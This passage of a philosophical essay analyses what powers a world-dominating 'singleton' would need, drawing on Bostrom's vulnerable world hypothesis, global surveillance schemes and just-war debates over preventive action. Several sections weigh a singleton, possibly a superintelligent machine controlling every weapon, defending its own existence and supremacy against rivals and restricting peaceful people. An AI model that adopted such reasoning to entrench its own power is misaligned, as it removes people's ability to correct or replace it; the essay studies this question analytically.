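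How much steering the mandate requires depends on how hard a good future is to reach. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of his series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that work on making the future flourish is roughly as high a priority as work on survival, because the problem is larger and more neglected, though probably harder to make progress on. According to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), the series treats the best future as a very narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), by MacAskill and a co-author, compares reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and close and the ship has good navigation. If the target is narrow, a singleton that must prevent every drastic shortfall has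 to steer humanity toward it.

The singleton would also have to settle a dispute about value first. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If value increases in proportion to the resources that people use well, a happy civilisation around one star achieves only about one part in 10²² of what was possible, which is almost as bad as extinction. But if value has an upper limit that a happy world almost reaches, the same civilisation has lost hardly anything. The paper also considers the view that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses, but takes no position on it. On that view, a kind, free and prosperous civilisation might still be an existential catastrophe, in which case the singleton would have to interfere.

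### The singleton as the catastrophe

A singleton could cause two of Bostrom's classes of existential risk. It could cause permanent stagnation by freezing technology for ever to block dangerous inventions, as the permanent version of Goertzel's Nanny might. It could also cause flawed realisation if it kept the surveillance it had built against terrorists and used it to rule badly for ever. Either mistake could last because a singleton would have no neighbour to correct it. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom adds that new technologies for surveillance and law enforcement might also make a singleton immune to revolt.

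Whether creating a singleton reduces existential risk can therefore depend on the definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to 0. Suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that such a government also had a 3 per cent chance of becoming a permanent and miserable dictatorship, and that this could not happen without it. Creating the government would remove a 1 per cent risk on the extinction definition, but on any of the three broader definitions it would replace that risk with a 3 per cent one. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum post replying to Bostrom, argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. Nobody has good estimates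 of either probability, but someone using the extinction definition would not need to consider the second.

The paper's own example concerns a smaller harm. Its world government reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes the future 5 per cent worse at all times. If a good future is worth 100, declining to form the government gives an expected value of 99, and forming it gives 95. The paper separates the effects with a formula for the change in expected value:

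(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Suppose a government would raise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe from 0.99 to 1, but would also make the future that follows worth 95 instead of 100. Compared with doing nothing, the reduced risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the worse future subtracts 1 × 5 = 5, for a net loss of 4. A singleton whose only aim was to prevent existential catastrophes would choose the government anyway, even if it counted drastic losses of value as catastrophes, because a 5 per cent loss isn't drastic. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post presenting the paper's argument, replied that most bad lock-ins would leave the world less than 10 per cent as good as it might have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. That would weaken the objection in most cases, but not when the loss is only 5 per cent.

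### Narrow or broad?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the extinction definition because it marks a natural division and is easy to understand, and they recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term will do. A clear definition also makes it easier for citizens to challenge how a singleton uses its mandate. They can use evidence about a virus to dispute whether it might kill everyone. They would have no comparable evidence about whether some new religion or style of government reduces the expected value of the future, and the singleton would usually win that argument. *Democratising Risk* makes a related complaint that abstract and ambiguous definitions in this field's research hide moral assumptions, and proposes studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. A broadly defined mandate would give a singleton power that depends on those hidden assumptions.

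A narrow definition, however, leaves out outcomes that many people fear as much as extinction. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be so terrible, perhaps because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, are likely to see a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. The narrow definition also gives the singleton the wrong incentives. If it cares only about preventing extinction, it has no reason to avoid becoming a dictatorship, and a population that it can watch and control completely may be the easiest to keep alive.

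A broad definition may not prevent this. A singleton that became a dystopia would be failing at its own job, but the singleton itself would decide whether it had failed. A dictator convinced that his rule was leading humanity to the best possible future would regard his opponents as an existential threat, and a broad mandate would require him to stop them.

One way round this is to use the narrow definition for the singleton's function and the broad one for a limit on its conduct. The singleton would have to prevent extinction, whoever caused it, and refrain from imposing permanent stagnation or dystopia, but it would have no duty to steer anyone towards a better future. Limiting only the singleton still addresses the risk of world dictatorship, because while it is working nobody else can become dictator without first overthrowing it. The limit is no easier to enforce than a broad mandate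 would be, but it gives a bad ruler no excuse for new powers, since he can comply with it by doing less.

The limit would not stop conscious life from slowly disappearing through millions of private decisions to replace people with machines, even if the singleton worked as intended. Founders who wanted the singleton to prevent this would have to include it in the function and decide who would judge whether a machine can feel.

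## What would a singleton need in order to block each kind of threat?

A singleton whose only function is to block threats needs different means for different threats. A police force that caught every lone bomb-maker would not stop two governments preparing to bomb each other. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019), which sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, works out many of these differences.

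### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

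- Limited preventive policing: states can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even with acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states think their security is at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

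Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. Stopping all technological development would cause permanent stagnation, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research can gain time, but it isn't enough if destruction remains easier than protection. How well the other three work depends on the type of vulnerability.

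### Type-1: easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In that case, Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. If he had explained the danger to his colleagues, he would have spread the knowledge, and if he hadn't, few of them would have agreed to stop publishing. A ban on nuclear physics would have left expelled students guessing at the reason. The authorities could have confiscated glass, but pieces would have lain around for years.

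A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation. The more damage one attack does, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

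Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and reducing their number helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows in advance how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the number of these people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would then cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a three-order range and 5 per cent of a six-order range.

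That leaves preventive policing, with surveillance close enough for the police to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Global governance can't replace it, since every government could obey a treaty against homemade nuclear bombs and still not know who was making one. But policing requires global governance if any state refuses to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. When one attack could kill billions, that state endangers everybody. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates.

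Better defences might make some of this policing unnecessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out research questions on governing advanced AI, considers speeding up defensive technologies in a world with broad access to AI. It concludes that where deterrence doesn't apply, defenders have to block each offensive technology. Vaccines might stop a pathogen but not a bomb, so a singleton relying on defence would have to succeed separately in every field.

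### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive preventive policing could become. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a tag round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Wearers may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers.

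If the price of watching one person for a year fell to about $140, he writes, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For about 7.6 billion people, the total cost would be $1.064 trillion. That is about 1.2 per cent of 2019 world GDP at market exchange rates (a little under $90 trillion), but about 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $130 trillion), which allows for the lower prices in poorer countries. The claim therefore holds only at purchasing power parity, and he doesn't say which measure he has in mind. The $140 is a supposition about future prices.

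Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. But those savings come from using the tags against ordinary crime. A minimal singleton, which only blocks threats, would have to spend the trillion dollars every year without those savings or widen its mandate.

False alarms might be the larger problem. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, there would be 7,600 plotters, and his ratio would mean 760,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping to that ratio would require a test that wrongly accuses only one innocent person in 10,000. With a test that wrongly accuses one in a thousand, there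 would be 7.6 million innocent prisoners. He mentions milder measures, such as making only people on a list of suspects wear tags, or barring suspects from buying dangerous materials.

Building such a system would take years, but a newly published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, though he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which the system works only if several independent parties consent and each official sees only what she legitimately needs. A singleton would struggle to provide this safeguard, because parties it can overrule aren't independent of it.

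### Type-2a: safe first strike

During the Cold War, missile submarines helped deter a surprise attack because strategists thought neither side could destroy the other's whole fleet at once. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, launches hard to detect, and warheads easier to destroy on the ground. Whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and survived relatively unharmed. Two governments that both preferred peace might then have rushed to attack, each fearing the other was about to.

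A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom says a race to build superintelligent AI could become a real example. The leading developer might have to either launch its system before it was safe or lose its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

Policing can't remove a Type-2a vulnerability, since the people who might start a war command the police. It could even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance might make disarmament treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic policing would do net harm unless states also had a reliable way to settle their disputes. In a note he considers rulers who kill much of their own population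 to stay in power. An automated police force could help them do this, but it might also let them keep power without mass killing.

The remedy for the threat of a safe first strike is a global governing body that can order every state to dismantle the weapons and carry out inspections as intrusive as the job requires. Bostrom allows that this body might keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter cheating. Changing motives is also more promising here than for homemade bombs, because only a few governments need to change. If both sides trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming.

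His warning about policing concerns separate states that each control their own police. The same police would be less of a threat to peace under a singleton that already controlled those states. If every country built its own Panopticon before establishing global governance, the world would pass through a period in which states were more powerful and there was still nobody to restrain them.

### Type-2b: worse global warming

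Bostrom imagines a climate several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of the roughly 3 °C in the forecasts he cites. No single driver or power company would cause the disaster, but each would have a reason to contribute to it. This is a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the acts together devastate civilisation.

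Appeals to conscience probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose a private action saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, and civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that half the world might take it to save less than 1 per cent, which is under $200 for someone who earns $20,000. If people became twice as altruistic and held out until the saving reached 2 per cent, that would prevent only the disasters where the saving is between 1 and 2 per cent.

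A state with perfect policing could enforce any limit on emissions, but it might set none and leave the effort to others. The singleton therefore needs authority to make every state do its share. Ordinary enforcement is then usually enough, because emissions take a long time to reach dangerous levels. The authorities can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. Bostrom gives one exception, a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. Stopping it early might require surveillance as intense as Type-1 threats do.

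### Type-0: surprising strangelets

In 1954 American scientists calculated that a test bomb called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it wouldn't contribute to the reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

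A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that causes accidental devastation when people discover or use a technology. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the key actors would have gone ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had pressed on for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, the case would fit Type-2a better, because rivalry would have driven them to take the risk. Bostrom's clearer example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet.

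Physicists have judged that outcome extremely unlikely, but their analysis could contain a mistake. Suppose they calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

To block this kind of threat, the singleton would need foresight, meaning people whose job is to look for hidden risks, and enough caution to delay something that looks worthwhile. It would also need the power to make less careful groups wait, because the leading laboratory's caution helps only if others don't then rush in with the same technology. Policing and enforcement between states don't help directly, because nobody is plotting anything or breaking an agreement.

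A single authority has an advantage when experts disagree. Bostrom mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which even a very unwise decision becomes likely if many actors can each go ahead alone, because only one of them has to misjudge it. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that an experiment is safe, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An equally reliable authority with a veto over all of them would have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly allowing it. The veto gives no protection against an error that the authority shares with the laboratories.

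### How far the argument goes

Bostrom's argument supports only limited powers of policing and global governance. Policing would need to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority, including most of those who hold power in a country, strongly condemns. Global governance would need to resolve only disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation, such as great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and the very worst tragedies of the commons. It wouldn't have to be legitimate. Under the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would suffice.

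These limits would make a reasonable start for a mandate, but the one on policing lacks a condition about severity. If 76 million people, about one per cent of humanity, practised a harmless religion that everyone else strongly condemned, suppressing it would pass the majority test. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. The founders could also require that the act threaten devastation. But the tags would still record everything else, so limiting the singleton's function wouldn't limit what its equipment could do.

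### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier draft in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, saying he had not yet seen any data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. He estimates that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

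The lack of a trend doesn't refute the hypothesis, because one discovery could break any trend. No one could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a 1944 chart of bomb sizes. But the lack of a trend does weaken the case for acting, since Bostrom says the reason for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

Hanson also objects that extreme cases make bad policy, and that anyone looking for overlooked benefits of governance should also look for overlooked harms. In his published paper, Bostrom answers this only partly, listing several harms but declining to judge the overall balance.

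The hypothesis is also very hard to test. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present governance. A cheap technology that killed everyone would disprove the friendly view, but nobody would survive to use the result. The danger of a technology also depends on the society that has it. Fire, for example, is much easier to handle in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Nielsen says he believed in a friendly world for most of his life but now takes the vulnerable one seriously.

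This means that nobody could prove a singleton's strongest powers unnecessary. Its founders could require it to identify a particular dangerous technology before using those powers. Whether that is safe depends on how much warning there would be, and Bostrom's case for building the Panopticon early assumes there might be very little.

Others would act earlier, on technology itself. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only after a dangerous invention has arrived. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He allows that this could count as risk assessment, one of Bostrom's existing countermeasures. The map would help with Type-0 threats, which call for foresight. For Type-1 threats it could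 be dangerous, because it would show people where to look, and a singleton that commissioned one would have to guard it as closely as any weapon. Nielsen describes how the bomb designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb but refused to explain it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* takes nearly the opposite view of research. It uses its own version of the urn to argue that fast progress on many fronts can lower the risk of drawing a black ball. That is plausible if protective inventions arrive in time, but less so for a weapon that can't be defended against. A commenter objects that critics exaggerate Bostrom's position, and that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for something like a pathogen that could kill billions in one release. The commenter is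 partly right, since Bostrom doesn't claim that the world should build such a system now. But he does say that a *general* capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

Surveillance might also create the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. Heavier policing could then produce more would-be destroyers, who would seem to justify still heavier policing. His evidence is a novel and the scholarship on totalitarian movements, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, so doubling it should add a similarly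 modest amount. That estimate doesn't cover the risk that the surveillance state itself becomes a permanent tyranny.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), a study of technology for building things atom by atom, finds the same conflict. Such manufacturing could improve surveillance, which would deter bioterrorism but could also help a totalitarian regime suppress every revolt. The study doesn't settle whether the net effect would be good. Nielsen is more hopeful that people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty. He notes that most existing systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, so obvious improvements remain untried. Outside oversight is possible in a world of many states, but a singleton's founders would have to find overseers it couldn't dismiss.

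### One function or a family?

The four types look like separate functions under the independence test. A sect brewing a pathogen requires policing even if every government is at peace, and two frightened nuclear powers require global governance even if there are no terrorists. The means test also separates most of them. An agency could have inspectors in every missile base without knowing what people were doing at home.

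Under the conflict test, however, threat-blocking is one function, even though its tasks need different powers. Suppose that strengthening a country's police would make a terrorist attack less likely but a war more likely. The singleton can decide whether to do it by asking which choice makes devastation less likely overall, without consulting any other aim.

The founders would probably still want different limits for different tasks. They might let the singleton search homes for a pathogen but not for evidence of excess emissions, and let it veto a physics experiment without giving it control of the laboratory. They can attach these limits to the powers without splitting the function. A mandate simply to block existential threats would leave the singleton free to use all its powers for any task.

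Threat-blocking also overlaps with the coordination function, but neither contains the other. Safe first strikes and runaway warming are devastating coordination failures, so a singleton that solved every global coordination failure would prevent both. It would not stop a lone bomb-maker in a country that policed its citizens as well as it could, because he wants the result. It also would not stop a fatal experiment that everybody had agreed to run.

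## Are preventing rivals and self-defence separate jobs?

Bostrom's definition of a singleton combines both jobs in one phrase, the power to prevent threats to "its own existence and supremacy". But existence doesn't require supremacy. Every state today exists without being supreme, and many small ones have survived beside stronger neighbours for centuries. Supremacy can also outlast heavy damage. If an earthquake destroyed a third of a world government's offices, the government would work badly for years, but nobody else would be any closer to overruling it.

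The word "its" could refer to the whole world order or only to the agency at the top. Here, self-defence means protecting the agency and its working order. Suppose that Mars became an independent state within easy reach of Earth. The world government would keep its officials, laws and taxes, but by Bostrom's definition there would no longer be a singleton. A mandate to preserve "the singleton" would therefore forbid Martian independence, while a mandate to preserve the agency would not. Someone could use the first wording to argue that the two jobs are the same, since a singleton that loses its supremacy ceases to exist. But the agency can survive that loss, just as a chess champion survives losing her title.

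### Saboteurs and settlers

Suppose forty people burn down a dozen of the relay stations that carry reports from the singleton's inspectors. They don't plan to govern anybody and couldn't if they tried, and the damage takes a month to repair. The singleton has a reason to catch them and guard the remaining stations in order to defend itself, but it has no reason to act against them in order to prevent rivals, because the forty will never match or overrule it.

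Suppose a settlement on Mars obeys the singleton's every order, pays its taxes and welcomes inspectors. Its resources grow by 3 per cent a year, while the singleton's grow by 1 per cent. If the settlement starts with a hundredth of the singleton's resources, it will draw level after about 235 years. If defending a planet is so much easier than attacking one that the settlement could safely refuse an order with a third of the singleton's resources, it will be able to do so after about 179 years. The settlers have threatened nobody, so self-defence gives the singleton no reason to act. To prevent a rival, it must act before the 179 years are up. Bostrom describes a friendly machine singleton as one that no other entity could threaten with destruction or stop from carrying out its plans. The settlers could eventually stop the singleton from carrying out its plans without ever threatening to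 destroy it.

The two cases pass the independence test in both directions. They also pass the means test, because spare parts and a repair crew would let the singleton survive the sabotage but do nothing about Mars, and a power to limit Martian shipbuilding would not help the relay stations.

The two jobs can conflict over space colonies. An agency with branches around many stars could survive the destruction of Earth, but distant branches may become rivals. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law requiring them to pass that desire on to their descendants. He adds that a singleton could postpone wide-ranging colonisation until it had the technology to ensure its long-term stability. If an asteroid were the main danger, an agency that cared only about survival might send the ships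 early and accept some disobedience, while one that cared only about supremacy would wait.

### Imminent attack and growing power

Writers on the ethics of war have long distinguished striking first against an enemy who is about to attack from striking first against a neighbour who is merely getting stronger. The philosopher Jeff McMahan sets out the usual terms in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*. Force against an attack in progress is defence, force against an imminent attack is pre-emptive defence, and force against a threat further in the future is preventive defence.

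Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) places first strikes on a spectrum. At one end is a formula that the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1842, which allows a first strike only when the need for it is overwhelming and leaves "no moment for deliberation". Walzer thinks this permits little more than raising one's arms against a blow. At the other end is preventive war. Francis Bacon wanted rulers to watch in case a neighbour grew, by gaining territory or even trade, until it became "more able to annoy them". Defenders of preventive war argued that the balance of power protected the liberty of Europe, and that an early war to preserve the balance would be smaller and less risky than a late one. Walzer replies that states are always gaining and losing power, so anyone who accepted this argument would have endless reasons for war.

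Walzer's main example is the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the king of Spain died childless, and the throne went to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis refused to rule out a future union of the two crowns, and an alliance led by Britain went to war to stop him dominating Europe. The Swiss jurist Vattel, writing in the 1750s, thought a state could use force against a neighbour that had shown signs of ambition, was about to gain a great deal of power and refused to give guarantees. Vattel drew up these conditions with Louis in mind, yet he admitted that the allies had been too suspicious. Walzer thinks the allies should have formed a closer alliance and waited to see what Louis did.

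Walzer's own test for a justified first strike is what he calls sufficient threat. The other side must clearly intend harm and be preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He applies this test to the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and its president had announced that if war came, the aim would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to begin the war itself, but he still considers Israel's first strike legitimate.

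A singleton acting in self-defence could follow the same rule. It could arrest the arsonists while they were buying petrol, or strike a fleet that was arming to attack it. It would need to look ahead only as far as hostile preparations extended, which might be weeks or a few years. Growth alone would not make the Martian settlement meet Walzer's first condition. A singleton preventing rivals, like Bacon's sentinels, could not wait for a hostile plan. It would have to forecast growth over centuries, because limiting a small settlement's shipyards is far easier than limiting those of an equal power. It would therefore need permission to restrict people who had done nothing wrong and might never do so.

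The old case for preventive war doesn't transfer to a singleton, because it was meant to stop one from forming. Eighteenth-century British statesmen accepted that a very unbalanced Europe would probably be more peaceful, but they fought to keep the balance because what Hume called "universal monarchy" alarmed them. A singleton would fight or regulate to preserve the imbalance, so its founders can't appeal to the liberty that comes from having several powers. They need some other reason, such as the claim that a second power could start an arms race that ends in extinction. Rival prevention would then be a means of threat-blocking, with the same limits.

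A singleton's founders could also object that Walzer is writing about killing. His complaint about preventive war is that it means killing soldiers who are not threatening anyone, and limiting a shipyard kills nobody. In a preface to the 2006 edition, he allows what he calls preventive force short of war, such as the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones that contained Iraq after 1991. But he allows it against brutal regimes with a record of aggression or mass murder, whose past gives reason to think they might do it again. The settlers on Mars have no such record. A milder method makes rival prevention easier to justify, but the singleton would still be restricting people because of what they could do.

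### Is a growing power already a threat?

The line between threat and growth is less firm than Walzer makes it look. McMahan points out that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend himself against harm that has already happened. He imagines a patient who will be temporarily paralysed from next week, and whose enemy has written a detailed plan to kill him then. The police don't believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. The attack isn't imminent, but McMahan thinks the patient may kill his enemy now. On this view, imminence matters largely as evidence that harm is coming. The philosopher Randall Dipert likewise argues that the morality of both pre-emptive and preventive war depends on how well one can know about the threat. Vergara's *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* goes further and distinguishes the two by the certainty that somebody's rights will be violated, however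 distant the violation is.

If they are right, self-defence has no fixed time horizon, and a singleton that somehow knew Mars would attack in 150 years could act now. The two functions would then no longer differ in time horizon, but they would still differ in a more important way, because self-defence requires evidence of an attack. A proof that the settlers would never attack anyone would end the singleton's case for self-defence but not its case for rival prevention, since peaceful settlers might still refuse an order.

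McMahan also considers what the people being restrained have done. He describes a five-year-old whose genes give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. Locking the boy up might be permissible, but it would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation. By contrast, someone makes himself liable to preventive action if he commits an offence that could itself justify some defence and that raises the risk of an unjust attack. A violent husband who holds his wife captive meets this condition, but a man who cheats on his taxes does not. A singleton writes the laws, so it could ban Martian shipyards and call any settler who built one an offender. On McMahan's account, that offence would be closer to cheating on taxes, unless the shipyard really did make an unjust attack more likely. The Martians are therefore more like the boy, though the prediction that they will do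 harm is far weaker. If the singleton restricts them anyway, it should at least compensate them.

A defender of a single function could reply that any capacity becomes a threat over a long enough time, because friendly settlers may have hostile descendants. Suppose that once Mars is strong enough to attack, a hostile government has a 1 per cent chance of taking power there each year. The chance of this happening at least once in a century is about 63 per cent. For an agency that expects to last for thousands of years, Bacon's sentinels start to look sensible, and Walzer's advice to wait for evidence of bad intentions seems better suited to shorter-lived governments.

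This argument shows that self-defence often gives a singleton a strong reason to restrain rivals, but it doesn't make the two functions the same. Bostrom mentions that advanced beings might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance in a way that others could verify, for example by scanning minds and controlling motives. Suppose the settlers used such a technique to make it impossible for them or their descendants ever to attack the singleton, while remaining strong enough to refuse its demands. The 63 per cent would fall to zero. Self-defence would no longer be a reason to restrain Mars, but the singleton would still be about to lose its supremacy. An agency that kept limiting the shipyards would be pursuing supremacy for some other purpose, or for its own sake.

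### How self-defence turns inwards

So far the challengers have been saboteurs and a distant settlement. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argues that a stable singleton would also have to regulate its own inhabitants' ordinary economic life. He begins with two scenarios in which evolution produces poorer and less valuable forms of life, though people often assume it tends to do the opposite.

In the first scenario, uploads (human minds running on computers) find it efficient to outsource their abilities to specialist modules. They stop doing their own arithmetic, then their own talking, and finally their own deciding. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. The result may be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings in it. In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but constant drudgery is the fittest way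 of life, so play, art and friendship disappear. Bostrom calls beings that keep consciousness and these interests "eudaemonic agents". They might die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of the universe's resources, which he also regards as a disaster because of the lost opportunity.

He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that competition will work this way, and that present comfort is poor evidence of how things will turn out. Someone who cared only about spreading his genes would give all he could to sperm banks, but few people try to have as many children as they can, because human tastes have not adapted to modern conditions. Uploads could adapt very fast, because they could copy themselves at will and double their numbers in days. Art and humour might survive as signals of ability, as a peacock's tail does, but an auditor who could inspect a mind directly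 would provide the same information more efficiently.

Preventing unwelcome types from ever arising would probably mean freezing society, and some people alive now would already choose to copy themselves and work endlessly. Bostrom argues that it would be better to change which types succeed, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic ways of life. The market wouldn't do this on its own. Powerful newcomers might rob the others or buy favourable laws, tastes might drift over generations, and the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good that each person would leave others to pay for.

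A single country couldn't do it either, because the tax would make it poorer than its competitors. If two equal countries grew at 2 and 3 per cent a year, the slower one would have less than a hundredth of the other's wealth after 500 years. Selection would then act between countries instead of within them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution.

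This step is sound if the aim is for eudaemonic beings to keep a large share of resources, but weaker if the aim is only for them to continue to exist. Bostrom concedes in a note that strict enforcement of property rights might limit their loss to resources they never owned, and a small country with strong defences might keep its way of life for as long as those defences held. He doubts that they would hold for ever, but that depends on military technology, and nobody knows the answer.

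Bostrom's claim about stability comes from a side argument, in which he imagines a general war for resources where some eudaemonic agents join the winning coalition on favourable terms. If members can bind themselves permanently, the coalition becomes a lasting alliance, which is a kind of singleton. He says that to be sure of staying stable, the alliance must have no external competitors and must regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. He expects this to involve separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous types.

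A singleton could protect its constitution from population growth by letting all copies of one mind share one vote. In a world democracy where each copy had its own vote, a single upload that doubled its numbers every week would outnumber today's human population after 33 weeks, and could then vote to abolish the constitution. The shared vote requires no tax on outsourcing, and it treats joyful and joyless uploads alike.

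For some singletons, the make-up of the population hardly affects stability. A superintelligent machine that controls every weapon doesn't depend on its subjects' votes or wealth, and it could stay secure while eudaemonic agents disappeared. The surveillance technologies that Bostrom thinks might make a singleton immune to revolt would work as well for a tyrant who cared nothing for art or friendship. A tax on the most productive inhabitants might even reduce stability, by giving them a grievance and slowing the growth of the singleton's resources. In that case protecting valued life would require the tax and self-defence would rule it out, so by the conflict test they are different functions.

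Bostrom's account also makes the regulation look less necessary than he first suggests. He says a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experiment, because it could still intervene later if some development turned malignant. If so, to remain stable it must notice dangerous changes and stay strong enough to reverse them. This means preventing rivals from arising within it, which calls for regulating the few groups that might grow beyond its control. Most non-eudaemonic agents would not be among them. Bostrom thinks many would be harmless or useful, such as unconscious robots that owned property and added to everyone's resources.

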